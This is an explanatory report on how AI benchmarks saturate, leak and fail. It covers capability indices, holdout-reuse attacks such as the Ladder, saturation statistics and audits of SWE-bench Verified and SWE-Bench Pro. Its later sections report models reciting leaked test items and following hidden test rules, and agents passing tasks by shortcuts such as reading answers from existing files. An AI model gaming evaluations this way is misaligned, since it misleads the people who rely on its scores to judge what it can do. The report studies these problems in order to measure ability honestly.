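Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a suite has twenty tests, and that a non-AGI has a 60% chance of saturating each one while an AGI has a 95% chance. If the results are independent among AGIs and among non-AGIs, a non-AGI would saturate the whole suite about once in 27,000 tries, and an AGI about 36% of the time. Someone who initially gave a model a 20% chance of being an AGI should then be more than 99.9% sure that it is one after it saturates all twenty. If instead any system that saturates one test saturates them all, twenty saturated tests provide no more evidence than one, and that person should be only 28% sure.

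Real suites fall between these extremes, but far from independence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks from different categories, so convergent validity is good but discriminant validity is poor. Epoch AI warns that comparisons over long periods inflate these correlations.

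A general factor describes how models differ from one another. It doesn't measure how good any of them is, so a group of models that are all weak could still produce a strong general factor. It also doesn't cover abilities that none of the benchmarks test. Ilić and Gignac thought the factor they found looked more like achievement (acquired knowledge and skill) than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

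### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because benchmarks rank models so similarly, Epoch AI combines them into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which is close to item response theory, the theory examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

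According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply the score rises around that point. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML are about equally difficult, but a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores. No model has to take every test, because the difficulty of two tests can be compared using the scores of models that took both. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

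The formula also implies that a small score gain near a ceiling can represent a large gain in capability. With ARC-AGI's slope, moving from 95% to 99% takes about eight ECI points. Epoch AI found that the best models had gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, compared with six for models without reasoning training. Those four percentage points therefore represent nearly seven months of progress at the faster rate, and a few faulty test items could hide them.

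Epoch AI's index used data from September 1, 2026, two days before Astra's release. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 162.5, followed by GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1. The 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8 and contains the estimates for the other three, so these scores don't establish which of the four was best.

No value of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) corresponds to AGI. The scale has no maximum, and its two fixed points are AI models, not people. Epoch AI also leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, so a model that saturated every benchmark would get no rating until someone wrote harder ones.

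A single number also can't represent differences in kind. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a second dimension after the dominant one and names it after Anthropic's Claude models. The problem would be worse if the scale included people. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and PhD-level science questions nearly impossible, while for many models it has been the other way round, so no single ranking of difficulty fits both.

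### Gaps that an average hides

A model that scores 100 on nineteen tests and 0 on the twentieth has the same average, 95, as a model that scores 95 on all twenty. But the first model cannot do one of the twenty things at all, which rules it out as an AGI under any definition that requires all of them.

Overlap between tests makes this worse. If nineteen tests measure much the same thing and one measures something else, the one that adds the most information counts for 5% of the total. Learning from experience is plausibly an ability that most tests in a suite would miss. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether a model improves by playing, and reported that AI seemed to struggle with it. A suite of nineteen exams and one such test could look almost saturated even if the model hardly learns from experience.

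Using a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average only partly solves the problem. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, but a low score above zero can still have little effect. If nineteen scores are 100 and the twentieth is 50, the ordinary average is 97.5 and the geometric mean is 96.6. Publishing the lowest score beside the average would be simpler and harder to misread.

### Goodhart's law

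The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A benchmark is informative at first because the easiest way to score well is to have the ability it tests, but once high scores are worth money, developers look for other ways to get them.

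Suppose that a score is the sum of a model's ability and its preparation for that test, and that the two are independent, normally distributed and vary equally across models. On average, half of a model's lead over the mean score then comes from ability. If some developers prepare much harder than others, so that the standard deviation of preparation doubles, only a fifth of the lead comes from ability, though the ranking looks just as clear.

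Krakauer says psychological testing lacks the feedback that exists between laboratories and known benchmarks. The contrast isn't absolute, since students do cram for exams, but they can't practise on millions of synthetic questions. Studying for an exam can also teach the subject, and training a model on hard mathematics problems may well make it better at mathematics in general. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to check whether a gain carries over to other tasks rather than assume that it doesn't.

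### Test sets that people use many times

A test set can become less reliable with repeated use, even if the answers stay secret and nobody trains on similar items, because every score reveals a little about the answers. Machine learning researchers call data kept aside for testing a holdout set, and they worked out the theory of reusing it about a decade ago, largely with prediction contests in mind.

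Scoring many models on the same test is safe when researchers choose all the models before seeing any score. For $k$ models and $n$ test items, the probability that any score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is then at most $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. With 4,000 items, this bound puts a single score within about 2.1 percentage points of its true value 95% of the time. For all of a thousand scores to be that reliable at once, the margin only has to grow to 3.6 points.

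The guarantee fails when people use earlier scores to design their next submission. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on a contest with hidden yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many random lists of guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and submits their majority vote. Each list kept agrees with the scored answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. In the paper's simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 answers counted toward the public leaderboard. The attacker's final entry scored far better than chance on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error from this attack grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ is the number of scored answers, so a hundred times as many submissions make the error ten times as large.

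*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls access to a holdout set. It compares a result on the training data with the result on the holdout set. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If they don't, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses Thresholdout can withstand grows only with the square of the holdout set's size.

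The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own method, limits feedback more simply. The leaderboard shows a participant's best result so far and updates it, with rounding, only when a new submission is better by a set margin. If the best error rate so far is 30% and the margin is one point, submissions with error rates of 29.5% and 45% both get "30%" back, while one with 28.4% gets "28%". The participant therefore never sees the small random fluctuations that the attack relies on.

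The proof works by counting the possible histories of feedback. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of $\eta$ the displayed result can improve at most about $1/\eta$ times, however many submissions there are. That keeps the number of histories relatively small, and a large enough test set gives accurate error estimates for all of them at once. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, and no method can do better than about $(\log k/n)^{1/2}$. Since $k$ appears only inside a logarithm, the Ladder's error bound grows slowly with the number of submissions.

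Blum and Hardt also re-ran a real contest from the platform Kaggle, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as the original ones, and the contest had shown little overfitting to begin with. One reason, they suggest, is that participants who only check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder's rule themselves. Heavy reuse makes a leaderboard vulnerable, but an old leaderboard isn't necessarily badly wrong.

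The protection weakens if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, and a company that tests many private variants of a model is in a similar position. AI benchmarks also tend to be small by this theory's standards. With 55 items instead of 4,000, the formula for the safe case guarantees a single score only to within 18 points, although that is a worst case and scores near the ceiling vary much less. The Ladder also can't stop a developer from training on thousands of home-made tasks in the style of the test, because that requires no feedback from the leaderboard.

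## Statistical studies of how benchmarks saturate

Heavy reuse, targeted training and real progress can all push the best scores on a benchmark close to the maximum. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks to find out how often this happens and which kinds of benchmark resist it. They first identified 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and other developers published on their own models between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and a fairly current leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps, for example in multilingual testing. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size and format, how its makers produced the questions, and the scores of the five best models.

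### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are near the ceiling and too close to tell apart statistically. If the top scores are that close but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Stagnation can end when developers find a better way to build models. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first ARC-AGI test as an example, in slides also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. Neither definition requires models to match humans, since models can all beat people and still differ clearly from one another.

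OpenAI used "saturated" differently in September 2026, to mean that one model was near the ceiling. When it wrote that GPT-6 Astra saturated ARC-AGI-3, the best Claude model in its table had 30.2%, so the benchmark still clearly separated the leading models. A claim about one model also depends on how close that model is to the ceiling. Clustering makes it harder to single out one model as AGI, because if a saturated suite proves that one model in the cluster is AGI, it proves the same for the others.

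A benchmark's ceiling is hard to estimate. It is often below 100% because some answers in the key are wrong. Krakauer estimated ceilings by fitting growth curves to the best scores over time. The curves level off at 94% for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and at 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But the best model had already reached 93% on GPQA Diamond by the end of 2025, and the curve for the programming test HumanEval levels off at an impossible 104%. Such errors are to be expected with only seven to ten data points per curve.

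Akhtar and colleagues avoid the problem by using the best score so far as the ceiling. The leading model is then at the ceiling by definition, so the ceiling condition rules out almost nothing.

### How the saturation index works

The index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the uncertainty in that gap. Call their scores $s_1$ and $s_5$, and let $n$ be the number of test items. The usual standard error of a score divides by $n$. Akhtar and colleagues instead divide by an "effective" size, $n^{0.5}$, so a test with 500 items counts as if it had about 22. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full $n$ the largest ones would have such small errors that they would hardly ever look saturated. The standard error of the gap is then

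$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{0.5}}}$$

Dividing the gap by this error gives $R = (s_1 - s_5)/SE$, and the saturation index is

$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

If the five models are tied, $S$ is 1, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues call values below 0.01 very low, those from there up to 0.3 low, up to 0.7 moderate, up to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or above very high.

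Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, the best model scores 95% and the fifth 92%. The numerator is $0.0475 + 0.0736 = 0.1211$. Dividing by 22.4, the square root of 500, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 7.4 percentage points. The 3-point gap is then 0.41 standard errors, so $S$ is about 0.85, which is "high". Dividing by the full 500 instead, for the same models and test, gives a standard error of 1.6 points and a gap of 1.93 standard errors, so $S$ is about 0.02, which is "low".

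The same recalculation is possible for the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues work through in an appendix:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, 1st to 5th (points) | $S$ with $n^{0.5}$ | $S$ with full $n$ | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 | 2.9 |
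| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 | 8.7 |

By the usual 95% standard, a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors counts as a real difference. LiveCodeBench's gap is larger than that, yet the index labels its saturation "high". Using the full $n$ doesn't suit the labels either, because MATH-500's saturation then becomes "low" even though only five questions out of 500 separate the best model from the fifth. The last column is easier to interpret than either version of $S$.

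Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their choices affect the results. Using the full $n$ as the effective size instead of $n^{0.5}$ leaves the benchmarks in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 11 of 60 (18.3%) keep the same label. The other 49 must all move towards less saturation, because a larger effective size shrinks every error. Giving every benchmark an effective size of one has the opposite effect, and 23.3% keep their label. Even using the top three models instead of the top five changes the label for about half. The researchers reasonably conclude that the order is stable, but any count of saturated benchmarks depends on the labels.

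The formula also treats the two models' errors as independent, although both models answered the same questions. In the example, suppose the better model got 475 questions right and the weaker one's 460 correct answers were all among those 475. The models then differ on only 15 questions, all in the better model's favor, which puts the gap at nearly four ordinary standard errors instead of 1.93. Readers can't see this overlap on a leaderboard that lists only totals.

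The comparison between the two models also depends entirely on those 15 questions, because the other 485 don't separate them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes this as how benchmarks normally age. Models solve the easy items early, so a growing share of the test doesn't show which model is better.

### How many benchmarks were saturated

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. This count includes stagnated benchmarks because the index doesn't measure how high the scores are. LiveBench has the highest index value in the table, yet its best models score only about 79%.

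The result is evidence about $q$, which in the earlier Bayesian example is how often a system that isn't an AGI would saturate a test anyway. The five leaders on MATH-500 were OpenAI's o3, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.5 and Claude Opus 4, all from 2025. GPT-5, from the same year, scored only 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI scale. At least under that definition, models well short of AGI can saturate a respected mathematics benchmark, so $q$ is high for a test like MATH-500, though it could be much lower for a varied suite.

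### What makes a benchmark last longer

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the benchmark properties together. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend wasn't statistically significant on its own. Popularity, measured by either citations or appearances in developers' reports, had no significant association with saturation once the researchers controlled for age.

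The finding about test size is partly arithmetic, because the formula for $S$ includes test size. With scores of 95% and 92%, going from 500 to 10,000 items lowers $S$ from 0.85 to 0.48 without any change in the models. Using larger tests is still good advice, because they can detect smaller differences, but the finding isn't evidence that large benchmarks are harder for models to master.

Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, though age still complicates the comparison because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average. Akhtar and colleagues mention ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. GPT-5.6 Sol has since come close to the ceiling on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so expert design may well have delayed saturation there but didn't prevent it.

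Several other supposed safeguards had no reliable effect. The 31 benchmarks with open answers resisted saturation no better than the 28 with multiple-choice or similar formats, and the two groups were similar in age. Tests made by filling different details into a question template did not differ significantly from the rest. Multilingual benchmarks appeared more resistant than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

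The most surprising result, that private test sets did not help, is based on only four private benchmarks out of 60. Akhtar and Reuel list the benefit of privacy among the myths their study disproves, but four benchmarks are too few to show whether privacy helps. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, that would have been weak evidence that privacy works, because at the overall rate of 48%, four randomly chosen benchmarks would all avoid high saturation about 7% of the time. And if privacy cut the rate to 25%, two or more of the four would still be highly saturated about a quarter of the time.

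Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether private test sets work, because they are meant to stop models from memorising the answers, not from learning the skill. Even if a private and a public benchmark saturate at the same age, the private score may be much better evidence of ability.

All of these are correlations, and they rely on incomplete leaderboards. Some leaderboards are out of date, and those for the same benchmark may use different scoring. Developers also stop reporting old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that neither GPT-5.6 nor Claude Opus 5 came with a score on MMLU or MATH-500. It warns against reading a missing score as proof of saturation, because a company may also drop a test to save money or because the result doesn't suit its marketing. Whatever the reason, the top five models on an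 old leaderboard can be ones that are no longer considered among the best.

### How closely the top models cluster

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, finds that the leading companies' models are getting closer in performance. One of its measures is Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on Arena's Elo-style scale. A year earlier, the top four had spanned about 97 points. A model with a 97-point lead over another should win about 64% of votes between them, and one with a 22-point lead about 53%.

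Elo ratings can cluster without saturating in the strict sense, because they have no ceiling. The clustering may also reflect what people ask. Two models that both handle everyday questions well will each win about half the votes, even if one is much better at research mathematics.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with over 12,000 questions, the top 15 models scored between 87.0% and 91.2%. The best and the fifth were 2.6 points apart. With that many questions, this gap is more than six ordinary standard errors, so it is very unlikely to come from the choice of questions. But Stanford HAI also estimates that changing the wording of the prompt can shift an MMLU-Pro score by about 2%, and adding more questions of the same kind would not remove this error. Sensitivity to prompt wording is a better reason to discount large test sets than the one Akhtar and colleagues give, though nothing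 suggests that the right discount is a square root.

The best models' scores sometimes cluster well below 100%. In tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, scores ranged from 60% to 90%, with as little as three points separating the top 15 models. The ten best models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, scored between 70.8% and 76.8% in February 2026, although faulty tests may explain part of that plateau. For someone who defines AGI by paid work, these clusters matter more than the ones near 100%, because they suggest that switching to another company's model won't fix most of the failures.

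Leading models' scores still vary widely on some benchmarks. In February 2026, the top 15 scores on ARC-AGI-2 ranged from 38.5% to 84.6%, and a test of how well models call external software tools had a spread of 21 points. The leading models would have looked nearly interchangeable on a suite made up only of benchmarks like MMLU-Pro, but adding ARC-AGI-2 would have revealed large differences between them at the time.

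### How long benchmarks last

Estimates of a benchmark's useful life have become shorter. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives one to three years, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives years or even months. The host of Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed* estimates months for most benchmarks and a year or two for very good ones. Stanford HAI reports that tests meant to stay hard for years are saturating within months.

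Individual cases fit this range:

- SuperGLUE, a language test from 2019, lasted less than 18 months before a model beat the human score.
- GPQA came out in late 2023 and saturated about two years later, by the reckoning of Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI. It outlasted the arrival of reasoning models, which finished off several mathematics tests. Burnham credits the effort that went into it, as experts had checked each other's questions.
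- ARC-AGI-3 lasted about half a year before Astra reached the ceiling.

These cases don't all measure the same thing. Beating the human score is not saturation as Akhtar and colleagues define it, and Astra was far ahead of its rivals when it reached the ceiling. People also tend to remember benchmarks that were beaten quickly.

The 60-benchmark study provides a partial check on whether benchmarks usually saturate within three years. If they did, nearly all of those older than five years should be saturated, but only 54.5% were highly saturated. Outdated leaderboards could account for some of the difference, and so could large test sets, which lower the index. The selection may also have excluded benchmarks that saturated quickly, since one that disappeared before 2022 had little chance of appearing in five later reports. A study that followed a fixed group of benchmarks from their release,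 including the ones that people stopped using, would give a better estimate.

Short lifespans are a particular problem for tests that take long to build. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, a model must recreate a program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. Its lead developer, Tom Adamczewski, intended it to be very hard, but models had mastered many of the early tasks before its release. They could recreate one program with about 16,000 lines of code, a task that Adamczewski guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. The design allows for harder tasks, since some existing programs have tens of millions of lines.

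Models lose their lead quickly too. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the organization's capabilities index for about a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months.

Burnham thinks a benchmark is worth building even if it is saturated on the day of its release, because people learn from it that AI can do a task they had thought was too hard.

### When saturation means that models have mastered the task

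Akhtar and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks in general. If a test is valid and the top models converge near its ceiling, those models may simply have learned to do the task. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation worst when the test has known flaws, because it creates false confidence that the question is settled.

Researchers have to look at more than the scores to tell these cases apart. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues did this in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) for CORE-Bench Hard, in which an AI agent has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. After an agent came close to the ceiling, they read records of what agents had done and found that, of the 45 tasks, 15 had errors and 20 allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems.

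The researchers repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. The best agent solved all of them, and the next four each missed one. The researchers then tested agents on 19 further tasks, mostly from fields the original benchmark hadn't covered, such as physics and engineering. The top five of 12 agents scored between 89.5% and 100%, too close to tell apart statistically. Scores stayed high both after the repairs and on tasks from new fields, which is good evidence that these agents can reproduce published results.

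The test in new fields is weaker than it looks, though. For an agent that solved 18 of the 19 tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate is about 75% to 99%. The researchers also removed five tasks after examining agents' failures and finding errors in them. Removing flawed tasks is reasonable, but looking for errors mainly where agents fail tends to raise scores.

CORE-Bench was also still useful for measuring things other than accuracy. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents repeatedly on the repaired tasks and asked how confident they were in each answer. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32%, and none was better than chance at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. Morris and colleagues wanted a test for AGI to include knowing when to ask for help, and on this evidence agents can saturate a benchmark without that ability.

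## Leaked test items and faulty tests found by audits

A benchmark's top scores can also be high because the answers were in the models' training data, and faulty tests can shift the highest score a model can reach. Neither problem is visible from the score alone, so researchers test models on new items, check whether models can recite the old ones, and review the tests by hand.

### How leaked items raise a score

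Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Suppose a model could solve a share $p$ of a benchmark unaided and remembers the answers to a share $c$, and that the remembered items are no harder or easier than the rest. Its score is then

$$c + (1-c)p$$

A model that could solve 60% of the items without leaked answers scores 72% if it has memorized the answers to 30% of them, and 96% if it has memorized 90%. For a model that could solve 95% without leaked answers, memorizing 30% adds only 1.5 points.

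Contamination often affects many models at once. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares how 47 public models perform on original and reworded questions, and finds that contamination raised scores but seldom changed which model came out ahead. Rankings can therefore still help someone choose between models, but an AGI claim depends on how high the scores are, which contamination distorts.

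### Re-tests with new and modified items

The simplest check for leaked items is to write a second test like the first and see whether models score as well on it. In 2024, researchers wrote GSM1k to match GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Accuracy fell by up to 8% for some model families and hardly at all for others, according to *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026).

A re-test from November 2026 found larger drops in current models. It used MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo made by modifying 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks. They changed the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, with the same harness, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones, a drop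 of 13.3 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 83.8% to 68.0%, a drop of 15.8 points.

With 89 tasks, these drops are about 1.9 and 2.5 standard errors, treating the two versions as independent samples. The true standard errors are probably smaller, because the versions share their tasks and each model had several attempts at each, so chance is unlikely to explain both drops. A more serious alternative is that the modified tasks may be harder than the originals. Testing a model known never to have trained on DeepSWE would show how much harder, but the comparison doesn't include one. Training on similar home-made tasks could also produce the drops without any leak. Both models still solved more than 60% of the modified tasks, so most of their ability carried over.

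Checking for leaks with reworded questions takes less work than writing new ones, but it misses much of a leak's effect. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on the exact wording of a hundred test questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases, compared with questions that had not leaked. An audit that compares originals with paraphrases would therefore detect only about 6 of the 25 points and miss 76% of the effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%. When the same researchers audited five open models with paraphrases and found no sign of contamination, they concluded only that the models had no clear advantage from the original wording.

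Paraphrasing test items can also make a model look contaminated when it isn't. Opoku and Banahene cite earlier work in which models known not to have seen HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased items. An audit that uses paraphrases therefore needs a control group of questions that no model can have seen.

Items that are newer than a model's training data can't have leaked into it. OpenAI's second version of ExploitBench relied on such items. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a related check, which compares several benchmarks to see whether scores on one rose suspiciously after that benchmark's release.

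### Models that recite the test

A model that can write out a test question that wasn't in its prompt has almost certainly seen it in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* applies this idea to four base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. In one case, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original.

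A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it word for word, including any answer options and the correct answer. On HumanEval, a programming test, 96.3% of the problems counted as leaked for ERNIE and 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points.

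The recalculated score is closer to a worst case than to an estimate of ability, because a model may also be able to solve a question it has memorised. For a fairer comparison, the last column of this table gives ERNIE's accuracy on the items it did *not* recite, calculated from the published figures in the other columns.

| Benchmark | Items leaked | Original score | Score with leaked items marked wrong | Accuracy on the other items |
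|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (only six items) |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the items not flagged as leaked. Either it could have solved most of the leaked items anyway, or it had memorised the other items too and the strict matching rule missed them. The data fit both explanations, so we know that the test leaked but not how much the leak raised the score.

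A finished model's output can also reveal that test items leaked. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 stated rules from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 kept following the original rule. A partial replication in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 on 1.

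A single apparent leak can mislead. When asked to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Harmony textbooks give standard ranges, so a model could know them without having seen the test. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation when a model follows a rule that its instructions contradict.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

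SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and has to change the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some of those tests fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

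The original 2023 SWE-bench had many faulty tasks, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task. In August 2024 it published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard part of model launches. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slowdown was due to the models' limitations or to faulty tests.

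OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4%, although three reviewers had approved each one in 2024.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, one description covers a single mathematical bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.

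OpenAI also looked for memorised answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. On one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for, and the model identified in its reasoning roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's ID number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same.

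The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and those are more likely to have faulty tests. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, which is still more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated. In an earlier review, Brand and Denain of Epoch AI rated the risk of contamination as high but considered SWE-bench Verified one of the best public tests of coding agents. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and repeats the 5–10% estimate. Epoch AI still runs 484 of the tasks, without internet access and with each project's later history deleted, so that models can't look up the fix.

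OpenAI's selection of tasks also made it likely to miss the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong solutions. *SWE-ABS* (2026) looked for this fault by generating wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, then writing new tests to catch them. This produced stronger tests for 251 of the 500 tasks. The stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the solutions that the researchers rechecked, and the five leading agents' scores fell by 14.6 points on average. Some of the new tests may be too strict, which would exaggerate the drop. Together, the two audits suggest that SWE-bench Verified scores can be too low on some tasks and too high on others.

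### When a high score is a warning

If the tests for a share $b$ of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct solution, a model that follows the task descriptions exactly can score at most $1-b$. For SWE-bench Verified, the 82 faulty tasks would put this limit near 84%. A model that scored 95% would have passed many tests that a correct solution should fail, most likely by remembering the original fix or guessing what the tests check for.

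This seems to have happened on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommended as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. AI agents supervised by humans had found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers had found 249.

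Some of these tasks are broken in the model's favour because their tests check too little. Subtracting these leaves about 23% of tasks that are unfair to the model by the agents' count and about 25% by the engineers' count, so an honest model should score no more than 75–77%. The best score was 80.3%, which is only a few points higher and has an innocent explanation. OpenAI says only that the overly strict tests reject many correct solutions, so a model may sometimes pass one by following the project's usual conventions. This explanation would be much less convincing for a score of 98%.

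A perfect score supports an AGI claim only if someone has checked that correct answers can earn one. This is better established for ARC-AGI-3 than for the coding benchmarks, because people have completed its games and a program decides whether a level is finished.

### Agents that pass by doing nothing

Faulty tests can also let agents score above zero without the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers task validity (an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested), outcome validity (the grader passes an agent only if it succeeded), and how openly a benchmark's makers report its weaknesses.

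In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a set of slides, Zhu reports the results of applying a checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. More than half had implementation flaws, and 80% did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design. The ten weren't a random sample, so these percentages are weak evidence about benchmarks in general, but they show that even popular benchmarks can be flawed.

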